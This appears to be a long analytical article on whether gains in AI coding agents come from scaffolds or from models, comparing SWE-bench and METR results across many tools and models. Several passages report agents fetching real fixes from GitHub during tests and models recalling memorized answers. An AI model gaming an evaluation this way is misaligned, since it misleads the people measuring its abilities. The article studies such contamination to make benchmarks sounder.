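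The supporter answered that Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason, and that METR doesn't specialize in building coding agents. The skeptic thought specialists wouldn't do *much* better on tasks like SWE-bench. METR had worked hard to improve its scores and beaten several scaffolds then available, though the skeptic conceded that some of those were worse than very basic ones. Companies also advertise SWE-bench scores when they launch models, but not for Cursor or Claude Code.

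The skeptic then doubted that the best scaffold available in three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model. The skeptic first said this about AI Village, a project where agents use ordinary graphical software, but had no strong opinion about that case. The skeptic was more confident about METR's tasks, because METR had gained so little from its own work compared with what it could have gained by waiting for OpenAI to improve the model.

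OpenAI's June 2023 update helped GPT-4 about as much as a year of METR's scaffold work did. But this comparison comes from one team working with one family of models, and a scaffold built three years later might use methods METR hadn't thought of.

The post's author relied on that possibility. When another commenter asked for a useful task that current models could do if elicitation (getting more out of a trained model) improved, the author listed general methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding. The author argued that people know much more about using models than they did three years ago, so they will probably know much more again in three years, even if nobody can name the discoveries now. This is a reasonable argument that some ability remains unused, but it doesn't show how much, or whether scaffolds rather than fine-tuning will bring it out.

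The commenter who had asked for an example thought the amount was small. In their experience, models failed to fix difficult bugs or answer questions about complicated code because they reasoned badly, and a scaffold could give only limited help. Detailed instructions for a particular task might help, but whoever writes them is doing part of the work.

Others took positions in between. One commenter thought that reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the ability that was easy to get from models, at least on tasks like those in training, and that spending far more computation on each task might be worth another 6 to 12 months of progress but would be too expensive to be practical. Another expected larger gains outside coding, where companies had put in less effort, and quoted Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop. Anthropic blamed many of the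 model's mistakes on a lack of scaffolding, but it counted additional training as scaffolding. The skeptic was also more open to the idea that better post-training could reveal hidden ability, as it had with reasoning models, though that would count here as an improvement to the model.

One commenter suggested asking the author whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people got the most out of them. Running old models in new scaffolds would at least partly answer that question.

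## Same model, different scaffold

Researchers can measure what a scaffold contributes by running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. In experiments from 2026, the gap between the best and worst scaffold ranges from too small to distinguish from chance to more than 60 percentage points. These experiments show how a scaffold can stop a model from finishing work it could otherwise do, but they mostly use recent models, so they can't show what GPT-4 would have done in a better scaffold.

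### Edits that never reach the file

The largest gap comes from changing a single tool. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) compares three ways for a model to edit a file. Bölük took files from React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, and introduced small bugs, such as a deleted check or a flipped true/false value. Sixteen models (one more than in the title) each tried 180 repair tasks three times with each edit tool.

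Codex's patch format has the model write out the changed lines according to strict rules. Claude Code has the model copy the old text and supply the new text, and rejects the edit if the copy is off by a single space or matches more than one place. In Bölük's format, the scaffold puts a number and a short code in front of every line it shows the model, and the model refers to lines by these labels instead of copying the old text.

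Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 6.7% of the bugs with the patch format and 68.3% with Bölük's format. With the patch format, it could usually work out the fix but couldn't write it in a form the scaffold would accept. The scaffold also rejected 50.7% of the patches from Grok 4, a stronger model.

The experiment exaggerates how much edit formats matter in ordinary work. Each task description named the file and the function and said what to restore, and the agents had no way to run tests, so the edit was almost the only thing they could get wrong. The 6.7% also came from a format that OpenAI designed for its own models. The gain over a more standard format was much smaller, at 5 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Bölük invented the winning format and maintains the scaffold he tested it in, though as a hobby.

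GPT-4 had the same problem. Bölük cites tests by the makers of Aider, a coding tool, in which a different edit format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably follow the better format, so it scored only 19% with it. SWE-agent's results are consistent with this, since removing its edit command hurt GPT-4 Turbo's performance more than removing any other part.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a gap almost as large. It tested the model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, on 350 GitHub issues. In the first setup, the model had to write its patch as text. Of these patches, 69.1% failed to apply, and the model resolved 19.3% of the issues. In the second, the model edited the files directly, and the benchmark's software generated the patch from those edits. Fewer than 1.5% of the patches failed to apply, and the model resolved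 71.2% of the issues.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the patches, whereas *When the Harness Outweighs the Model*, a blog post with advice for Codex users, cites an earlier version of the result as evidence that a good scaffold helps a model recover from its failures. The first setup had a clerical error that no working product would have, so the 52-point gain is weak evidence about the choice between two products.

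The result helps explain GPT-4's first score on SWE-bench. In 2023, GPT-4 produced a patch that applied for 34% of the tasks, about the same share as GLM 5.1 in the faulty setup. About 62% of GLM 5.1's applied patches resolved the issue, compared with about 5% of GPT-4's. The tasks were different and GLM 5.1 could explore the code first, so the model doesn't account for the whole difference. But if all of GPT-4's patches had applied and succeeded at the same rate, it would still have resolved only about 5% of the issues, so rejected edits explain only a small part of its low score.

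### Tools that a model doesn't know how to use

With the patch problem fixed, Zheng and colleagues compared seven scaffolds, running each one three times with each of three models.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6-flash | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 62.8% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 60.9% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 58.3% | 69.7% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 56.8% | 69.1% | 76.5% |
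| nanobot | 52.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 45.1% | 65.7% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 38.5% | 62.9% | 71.5% |

The largest gap is 24.3 points, with Qwen 3.6-flash. A lot of it comes from GenericAgent, whose designers set out to use as few tokens as possible. It was also the cheapest scaffold with every model, at $39 for the full set of tasks with Qwen, compared with $104 for Hermes Agent. Meta-Harness is a version of GenericAgent that another AI model rewrote, using feedback from the same tasks that determined its score. Without these two, the gaps shrink to 10.3 points for Qwen, 4.4 for GLM and 5.6 for DeepSeek. (Several of the researchers work for TokenRhythm, a company that makes a scaffold of its own. That scaffold isn't in the table, but the company benefits if people think scaffolds matter.)

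*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. The study ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks, including software engineering, business records and other office work. Agents got partial credit for finishing some of a task. For the other nine models, the best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart.

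Goose doesn't have a tool for reading text files, because a model can read them through the command line. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen kept trying to call one anyway. It made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't have, but no such calls in OpenCode, which has a file reader. Other models used the command line. On one task, Qwen got past this problem, read the right files and queried the database, but it never wrote a plan and didn't create six required files.

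The problem came from the combination of Qwen and Goose. Two of the other models got their highest scores in Goose, though only by a small margin, so it wasn't a bad scaffold in general. Qwen wasn't a hopeless model either. A better scaffold or a model that could adapt to its tools would have solved the problem.

Gaps like this are rare, so the choice of scaffold isn't very important on average. Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model using some of the tasks, then tested those choices on the rest. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points compared with using one scaffold for every model, and left the average score almost unchanged. They ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps are probably noise.

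*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a 23.8-point spread between six scaffolds running the same set of models in an earlier version of Harness-Bench. In the current version, which has more tasks, the scaffolds' overall averages range from 59.7 to 66.3, a spread of 6.6 points.

### Running out of room

A scaffold can also hurt a model's performance by letting its context window fill up. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested this by running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two configurations of one scaffold, Yuj. Lewis limited the model's context window to three sizes.

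In the first configuration, the scaffold kept the entire conversation in the prompt and stopped the run when the context window was full. In the second, it started shortening old tool results once the prompt took up half the window. The four newest results stayed complete, and older ones kept only their beginning and end. On one Django bug, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The second configuration also warned the model when it repeated a failing command or kept reading without editing, and it caught a few predictable command mistakes.

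| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with managed history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the model often ran out of space while still reading code. Lewis estimates that the second configuration let the model read more than twice as much before half of its runs filled the window without making an edit. With the largest window, almost no runs filled it, and the advantage disappeared.

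Lewis built Yuj, and the comparison favors it because the other scaffold stops when the window is full, whereas Codex would summarize the conversation and continue. The second configuration also used more than twice as many prompt tokens in the smallest window, because its runs lasted longer. Each task ran once per configuration, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the shorter history from that of the warnings. Still, Lewis got gains from three other open models without changing any settings, and one of them, Devstral, went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

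This experiment is more informative about 2023 than most of the others because GPT-4's window in the original SWE-bench test was 32,768 tokens, between Lewis's two smaller sizes. An agent built on that model would probably have gained a good deal from careful management of its history. But in Lewis's experiment, a larger window helped more than better management did. With the same scaffold, the model solved 43 tasks with the smallest window and 102 with the largest, about twice the gain that the second configuration made with the smallest window. This comparison is rough because Lewis ran the three sizes at different times. Much of the improvement since 2023 could have come from developers training models to handle longer inputs.

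Managing the history badly can be worse than leaving it alone. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the scaffold Nanobot. In 38 of them, Nanobot shortened a tool result before the model had seen it. In one case, the model repeatedly read the same file in small pieces and didn't start writing the fix until its 46th request.

### Stopping before the work is done

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex. That is about 12 more tasks out of 89. Trivedy (2026) explains how in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*.

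In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped, often without testing anything. LangChain changed the instructions to tell the model to write and run tests and compare the results with the task's requirements. It also changed the scaffold to intercept the model when it tried to finish and remind it to check its work.

Other changes dealt with wasted effort. The scaffold listed the available folders and programs at the start and warned the model when time was running short. Some agents had tried ten or more small variations on an approach that didn't work, so the scaffold suggested reconsidering the approach after many edits to the same file.

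How long the model thought also affected the score. At the highest reasoning setting, the agent scored 53.9% because it kept running out of time. One setting lower, it scored 63.6%. The final version used the highest setting for planning and for checking the result, and the lower one for the work in between. A scaffold can choose the setting, but the model does the thinking, so it's debatable whether this part of the gain counts as tooling.

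LangChain probably wouldn't gain the full 13.7 points on other work. It studied the agent's failures on Terminal-Bench, made changes to prevent them, and reported the score on the same tasks. Some changes, such as the warnings about time limits, were useful mainly because of how the benchmark works. The company also sells LangSmith, the product it used to collect and study the failures.

Gaps of this size also appear on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% there in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. But the leaderboard is a collection of voluntary submissions, not a controlled experiment. When METR measured time horizons, it found no significant advantage for GPT-5 in Codex.

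### Popular scaffolds compared

An agent's score varies somewhat from run to run, even if nobody changes anything. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of the same model in the same scaffold on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Most comparisons of scaffolds include only one or two runs of each combination of model and scaffold, so a higher score can easily be due to luck rather than a better design.

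Liu and Han dealt with this by rerunning the same combinations of model and scaffold and comparing the differences. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. All seven tried the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also tried nearly all the rest. The table shows the first run of each combination on the larger set.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
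|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5% | 79.3% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7% | 95.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9% | 93.4% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, and the margin of error rules out an average difference of more than about 1.2 points. Of the three scaffolds, these two send the model the most and the least text at each step. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

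Two models were clear exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode on the larger set, apparently because some of its responses hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't let it continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in OpenCode on the hardest tasks, solving 27 of 45 in both runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent.

These reruns also cast doubt on the idea that each scaffold is good at different tasks. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) describes tests of four small models in five scaffolds on 413 issues. With one model, SWE-agent and DeepSeek's scaffold solved almost the same number of issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. We would expect some of that from chance alone. In Liu and Han's experiment, the tasks that only one scaffold solved in the first run were different from those that only it solved in the next.

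Two smaller studies found similarly modest differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, all three scaffolds solved between 48% and 50% of the tasks. With MiniMax M2.5, the Goose scaffold solved 38% and the other two each solved 46%, a gap of four tasks. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds mostly the same instructions, including advice on debugging and testing, so their results may understate the differences that users would see.

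The research institute imec ran Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 tasks with two models. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* reports that every combination solved between 28 and 33 tasks. However, imec left out some runs in which agents in Pi got stuck, repeated gibberish and had to be shut down after four hours, so the results make Pi look more reliable than it was.

A scaffold could also look better at programming just because it makes the answers easier to find. Liu and Han cut off internet access after noticing that agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of early runs. imec let its agents use the web. Zheng and colleagues found that fixes were available even offline, because some of their tasks came with a copy of the project's later history. When they removed that history, the score of Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points.

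### How much the bill changes

Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two solved similar numbers of tasks.

Most of that difference is probably an accounting error. Vats and Golev took the token counts from the scaffolds themselves, and Goose's count comes to about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus. That is far too few if Goose resends the conversation every turn, as scaffolds normally do. In Harness-Bench, where Yao and colleagues counted all tokens passed between the scaffolds and the models, Goose used 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode used 331,000. The tasks were different, but that is unlikely to explain why the ratio was 1.3 in Harness-Bench and 40 in Vats and Golev's data.

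The cost of running the same model can vary a lot between scaffolds, even when measured more carefully. Liu and Han calculated each run's cost from its token counts, using one price list per model. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, while for another model it cost three to four times as much. The scaffold that sent the least text at each step sometimes used the most tokens overall, because the model took more steps.

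imec measured the cost of renting the hardware. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, a full set of tasks cost $22.80 in Codex and about $45 in either Claude Code or Pi, for almost the same number of solved tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, the three scaffolds cost between $9 and $10.26.

The scaffold may also affect how an agent fails, which matters to whoever checks its work. In Vats and Golev's tests, Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, while a third scaffold, OpenHands, more often submitted a wrong answer or ran out of turns. OpenCode tended to run out of time. The pattern was similar for both models.

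### Thirty-five versions of one scaffold

If scaffold engineering were steadily making agents better, newer versions of a scaffold should beat older ones with the same model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* tests this on 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source scaffold for Alibaba's Qwen models. Every release used the same model and had two attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

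The resolve rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant upward trend, and the highest rate came from one of the earliest releases. Average token use rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Instructions and tool descriptions grew by about 8%, and agents took 18% more turns.

Some updates made the agent less efficient. Version 0.1.5 rewrote the search tools and changed how the model saw their results. It used 52% more tokens than the version released a day earlier and solved the same share of tasks. Version 0.3.0 more than doubled token use, though the share of tasks solved also rose, from 26% to 33%. Both updates had passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software runs, not how well the agent works. The researchers note that users who notice a decline after an update usually blame the model.

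It's less certain that particular updates made the agent *worse* at solving tasks. The two attempts at each task had different outcomes about 12% of the time. With that much noise, the scores of 35 identical versions would probably spread over about 10 points, so much of the 16-point range could be luck. The ten-minute limit on each attempt may also have lowered the scores of newer versions that took more turns.

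The study shows that thousands of changes to a scaffold can make very little difference overall. But it covers only a few months of one product with one model, and Qwen Code already had a working agent loop by the first release tested. The study therefore can't show that scaffold work was useless in 2023, when developers were still figuring out the basics.

For some tasks, models do worse with even a basic agent loop. Shibaev and colleagues had models write a single missing function, either from a prompt that contained the surrounding file or as agents that had to open the file themselves. The models did better from the prompt than as agents limited to ten steps. One model that had been trained as an agent needed a limit of 75 steps to do as well with the scaffold as without it.

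### When the scaffold decides success

An agent's success depends on its scaffold when the scaffold blocks something the model could otherwise do. GLM 5.1 could fix most of its bugs but couldn't reliably write a patch by hand, and Qwen3.6 could solve many more tasks once its context window stopped filling up. A fairly simple repair worked in both cases because the model already had the ability. GPT-5.2-Codex could also test its own code, but often didn't until LangChain's scaffold prompted it to.

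The scaffold also matters a lot when it gives a model different tools from the ones it is used to, as Goose did with Qwen3.8-27B. Narrow training can make this worse. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. This finding is the strongest support here for the joint view, though the popular models in Liu and Han's own tests mostly switched scaffolds without much trouble.

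Once a scaffold offers a reliable way to edit files, a command line and enough room to work, a more elaborate one mainly changes the cost. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.1% of the larger set of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, only 2 percentage points less than in Claude Code. This is evidence against the prediction that new models should do much worse in a minimal scaffold.

Small gaps between scaffolds in 2026 don't show that scaffolds never mattered. Today's scaffolds may get similar results because their developers have all learned the same lessons. Nobody sells a coding agent that has to write patches by hand, so comparisons between products leave out the most important improvements. But mini-SWE-agent contains very few of those lessons. It is close to the plain shell loop in which GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite in 2024, so most of what makes that design work so well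 now must have come from the models.

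## Same scaffold, different model

If better models account for most of the progress, newer models should do much better than older ones in the same scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent suits this test because it does very little and benchmark teams have run it with dozens of models since July 2025.

### How mini-SWE-agent works

The agent is about 100 lines of Python. SWE-bench (2025) published the code and the settings it uses for every model. On each turn, the model writes an explanation of its next step and exactly one shell command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. A run ends when the model submits its work with a specific command, or when the run reaches 250 steps or a cost of $3.

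Otherwise, the scaffold only stops commands that take more than 60 seconds, returns an error message if the model writes no command or more than one, and cuts long outputs to their first and last 5,000 characters while suggesting a narrower command. It never shortens the history. It has no search tool, editor or syntax check, so the model has to find and change code with ordinary Linux commands.

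Every model gets the same prompt and the same single tool, so any difference between two models' scores comes from the models or from luck. SWE-bench's scaffold also isn't tuned to raise scores. But its prompt does recommend reproducing the bug, editing the code, rerunning the reproduction and testing edge cases, and it includes sample commands for editing files. Developers had to work out much of this advice while building earlier scaffolds.

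The scaffold has also had one important change. Version 1 extracted the command from the model's text, while version 2 uses tool calls. According to SWE-bench, scores from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 64.9% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold SWE-bench announced in July 2025. In February 2026, Willison reported that Claude Opus 4.5 led the official leaderboard with 76.8%.

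Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, kept a longer SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, with 84 results from mini-SWE-agent. The last result is from September 2026, when Vals AI retired the benchmark because the top scores were so close to 100%. The table shows some of these results, roughly from oldest to newest, broken down by how long each task would take a person.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
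|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The largest gains were on the longest tasks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the score rose by 10 points on the shortest tasks and by 50 points on those that take one to four hours. We would expect this pattern if small errors add up over many steps and newer models make fewer or catch more of them. But there are only 42 long tasks, and even these are short compared with most software projects.

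The scaffold can do poorly even with a recent model. Cohere's Command A, released in early 2025, is one of the oldest models on the list and scored only 7.8%. It used about 81,000 tokens per task, while most of the others used around a million, so it probably stopped early on many tasks.

These scores also depend on who ran the test. In SWE-bench's tests, GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting scored about the same as Sonnet 4, which is around four points below Vals AI's 69.0% for GPT-5. The two lists' scores for Opus 4.5 are much closer. Changing the scaffold partway through a series of tests can cause larger problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified tests in February 2026. Models did significantly better after the upgrade, so scores from before and after it can't be compared.

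### GPT-4o in its best scaffolds

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a reasonable stand-in for the GPT-4 era because many teams built scaffolds for it. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists official SWE-bench Verified results, including 22.4% for GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent. GPT-4o scored about the same in that scaffold. *Satori-SWE* (2025) collects scores for GPT-4o and some of its successors in several scaffolds.

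| Model | SWE-agent | AutoCodeRover | Agentless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.0% | 28.8% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 46.2% | 50.8% |
| o1 | – | – | 48.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.2% | – | – |

In 2024, the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model. Moving GPT-4o from SWE-agent to Agentless added 15.8 points, while replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 11 to 17 points, depending on the scaffold. Taken alone, these results suggest that tooling was about as much of a bottleneck as model capability.

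Scores rose much further than that with later models. On Vals AI's list, 22 models scored above 80% in mini-SWE-agent, more than twice GPT-4o's score in Agentless. GPT-5.5, with only a command line, beat GPT-4o's best score by 44 points. GPT-4o didn't come close to matching it in the scaffolds people actually built for GPT-4o, whereas the tooling view implies that a weak model in the best scaffold can match a strong model in a simple one.

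The same is true when both models use SWE-agent, whose interface Yang and colleagues designed around GPT-4 Turbo. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark*, GPT-4o scored 27.2% with SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 47.4%, o3 49.8% and GPT-5 68.8%. GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 scored within a point of their mini-SWE-agent results, so SWE-agent's special tools, which had helped GPT-4 Turbo a lot, seem to have made no difference to them.

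Newer models didn't cost more to run either. Opus 5 cost an average of $1.29 per task, while GPT-4 Turbo had cost $1.67 in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite. However, the newer models processed far more text for that money.

These results don't show how well GPT-4o could have done in the best possible scaffold. GPT-4o may have done best in Agentless, which doesn't let the model choose its own steps, because it was bad at choosing them. If so, a scaffold could make up for part of that weakness by taking decisions away from the model.

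This kind of help may not carry over to other work. SWE-bench notes that developers have to engineer Agentless's search for each programming language. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), GPT-4o with a version of Agentless resolved 36.2% of Python tasks, 11.7% of Java tasks and no more than 7% in each of six other languages. But o1's scores also fell sharply outside Python, so the other tasks may have been harder. GPT-4o's 38.8% is a good result for the kind of task the scaffold suited, but it probably overstates the model's general usefulness.

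### The missing experiment

The cleanest test would be to run GPT-4 in a modern scaffold, but nobody seems to have published SWE-bench results for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo in a scaffold from 2025 or 2026.

The closest result on SWE-bench comes from Vals AI, which tested GPT-4o in a 2025 setup of SWE-agent. GPT-4o scored 27.2%, only about four points more than it scored in SWE-agent in 2024, and the two tests used different versions of the model. If a year of work on the scaffold had let the model use much more of its ability, we would expect a bigger gain.

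METR came close to running the experiment on its own tasks. In January 2026, it moved its tests from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which also changed the scaffold. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of GPT-4 Turbo fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes. METR had also changed many of the tasks, and those changes probably account for most of the fall, since the March 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes on the new tasks even though METR had tested it on the old system, before OpenAI withdrew it.

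METR isolated the scaffold's effect on GPT-4o by running the model on the same tasks in Vivaria and in Inspect, which has a newer scaffold. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect, and its success rate was significantly higher in Vivaria. The drop is weak evidence against the tooling view, because METR wasn't switching systems to get more out of old models, and Inspect's scaffold is much simpler than Claude Code.

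A proper experiment would adapt the prompts and tools to GPT-4 Turbo, then run it in both mini-SWE-agent and a full modern scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo's starting score on Verified is 22.4%. If tooling was the bottleneck, the full scaffold should take it most of the way to current models, perhaps past 60%. If the model was the bottleneck, it should score from about 20% to 40%, the range GPT-4o reached. On the joint view, the score should improve little or even fall without the adaptation.

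GPT-4 Turbo would probably score lower in mini-SWE-agent than in SWE-agent, because it had already done worse in a plain shell. If it scored 60% in mini-SWE-agent, that would be strong evidence against the view that model capability was the bottleneck, because it would mean a few instructions in a prompt had been enough to reach that score.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements go back further than mini-SWE-agent's, to the original GPT-4. The table uses METR's January 2026 figures for every model except Opus 4.6, whose estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

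| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
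| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update added much longer tasks. By then, Faisal reported, the best models could finish about a week of human work.

METR changed scaffolds over this period. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most of the earlier models ran in one METR scaffold, with small modifications for o1 and o1-preview. METR moved to Inspect in January 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization also tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable scaffold, which may be ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex.

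These changes are too small to explain the trend. When METR ran five models on the same tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, the largest difference was a factor of about 1.5, for GPT-4o. By comparison, the time horizon of Opus 4.5 is about 90 times that of GPT-4. METR also compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference.

The factor of 90 shouldn't be taken too literally. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably also explains why GPT-4 Turbo's estimated time horizon could fall by more than half when METR revised its tasks.

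In March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated its estimates for recent models more than those for older ones. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix reduced some recent estimates by up to 20%, so the table's figures for 2025 models are a little too high. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a plausible error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single number in the table.

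### Faulty tests

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems with the benchmark: tests that reject correct solutions and models that have seen the answers.

OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it uses a different name. Other tests check for features that aren't in the issue.

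That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. Opus 5 resolved 485 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. A strong model might guess some of the missing details, and the reviewers might have been too strict, but these are unlikely to explain all 67. Scores above the mid-80s are therefore poor evidence of better programming.

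The comparison with GPT-4o still holds despite this problem. Suppose we exclude all 82 flawed tasks and assume the best case for GPT-4o, that it solved none of them and GPT-5.5 solved them all. GPT-4o would then have solved 194 of the remaining 418 tasks (46%), and GPT-5.5 would have solved 331 (79%). The gap would shrink from 44 percentage points to 33.

Some of the tests have the opposite flaw and accept incorrect fixes. *UTBoost* (2025) added stricter tests and regraded the leaderboard, which reduced GPT-4 Turbo's score in SWE-agent from 22.4% to 21.8% and GPT-4o's from 23.2% to 22.4%. These changes are far too small to matter here.

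### Leaked answers

Memorization is harder to deal with because it can affect even tasks with good tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task, to see whether they could recall details they hadn't been given. All three could for some tasks. Given the ID of one Django task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including the exact line numbers. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an option from a later version of Django that the hidden tests required.

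OpenAI didn't estimate how many points memorization added. Memorization may have raised GPT-4o's score too, since the fixes were public before SWE-bench came out in 2023. But newer models were probably trained on more discussion of the benchmark, so memorization weakens the comparison by an unknown amount.

Agents can also look up the answer during the test, so Epoch AI removes each project's later history and blocks network access. Liu and Han also cut off the internet, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 86.0% on Vals AI's list. The setups differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from looking up answers. Even without internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 90% of Liu and Han's tasks.

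SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, provides a better check because OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers in it. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, both in Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model a plain command line.

Software engineers wrote the problems in SWE Atlas, the benchmark on which native scaffolds showed an advantage, specially for it. Raghavendra and colleagues compared agents' work with the reference solutions on its refactoring and test-writing tasks and found no clear sign of memorization. They didn't report the same check for its 124 questions about codebases, but that part has public scores for the longest series of Claude models. An answer to one of these questions counts only if it meets every item on its checklist. The later scores come from Raghavendra and colleagues'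 public leaderboard.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 30.0% | 33.3% |
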